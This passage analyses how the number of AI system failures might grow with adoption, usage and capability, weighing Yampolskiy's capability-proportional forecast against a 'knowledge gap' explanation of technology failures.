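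Theories of adoption describe use, not reliability. If the number of users follows an S-shaped curve, and use per user and the failure rate stay constant, the yearly number of failures will follow the same curve and level off. ChatGPT's slower growth fits the later part of such a curve. Gemini's sevenfold rise in requests is evidence against applying the curve to total use. Agents further weaken the link between the number of users and the amount of use, because they can work while their users are asleep. Computing power and electricity still limit total use, but those limits may be far away.

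Yampolskiy forecasts that failures will increase in proportion to capability. If capability doubles every seven months, it grows about 3.3-fold a year. The failure rate could not grow that fast for long, because a rate of 5% would reach 16% after one year, 54% after two and more than 100% after three. The number of failures still could. For example, if requests grew sevenfold in a year and the failure rate fell by about half, failures would grow about 3.3-fold.

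Testing that version would require choosing a measure of capability in advance and checking whether failures grew by the same factor. Mengesha and colleagues estimated a 1.7-fold rise in harmful chatbot conversations about self-harm, which suggests slower growth, but their estimate covers only one kind of failure.

In a 2021 paper, Williams and Yampolskiy attribute failures to a "knowledge gap" between how widely people use a technology and how well they understand it, a more specific explanation than capability. They write that technologies tend to have fewer and less catastrophic failures as they mature because this gap shrinks. On this view, failures become more common when use spreads faster than understanding, and a capable system that people understand well could fail less often than a weaker one they understand poorly.
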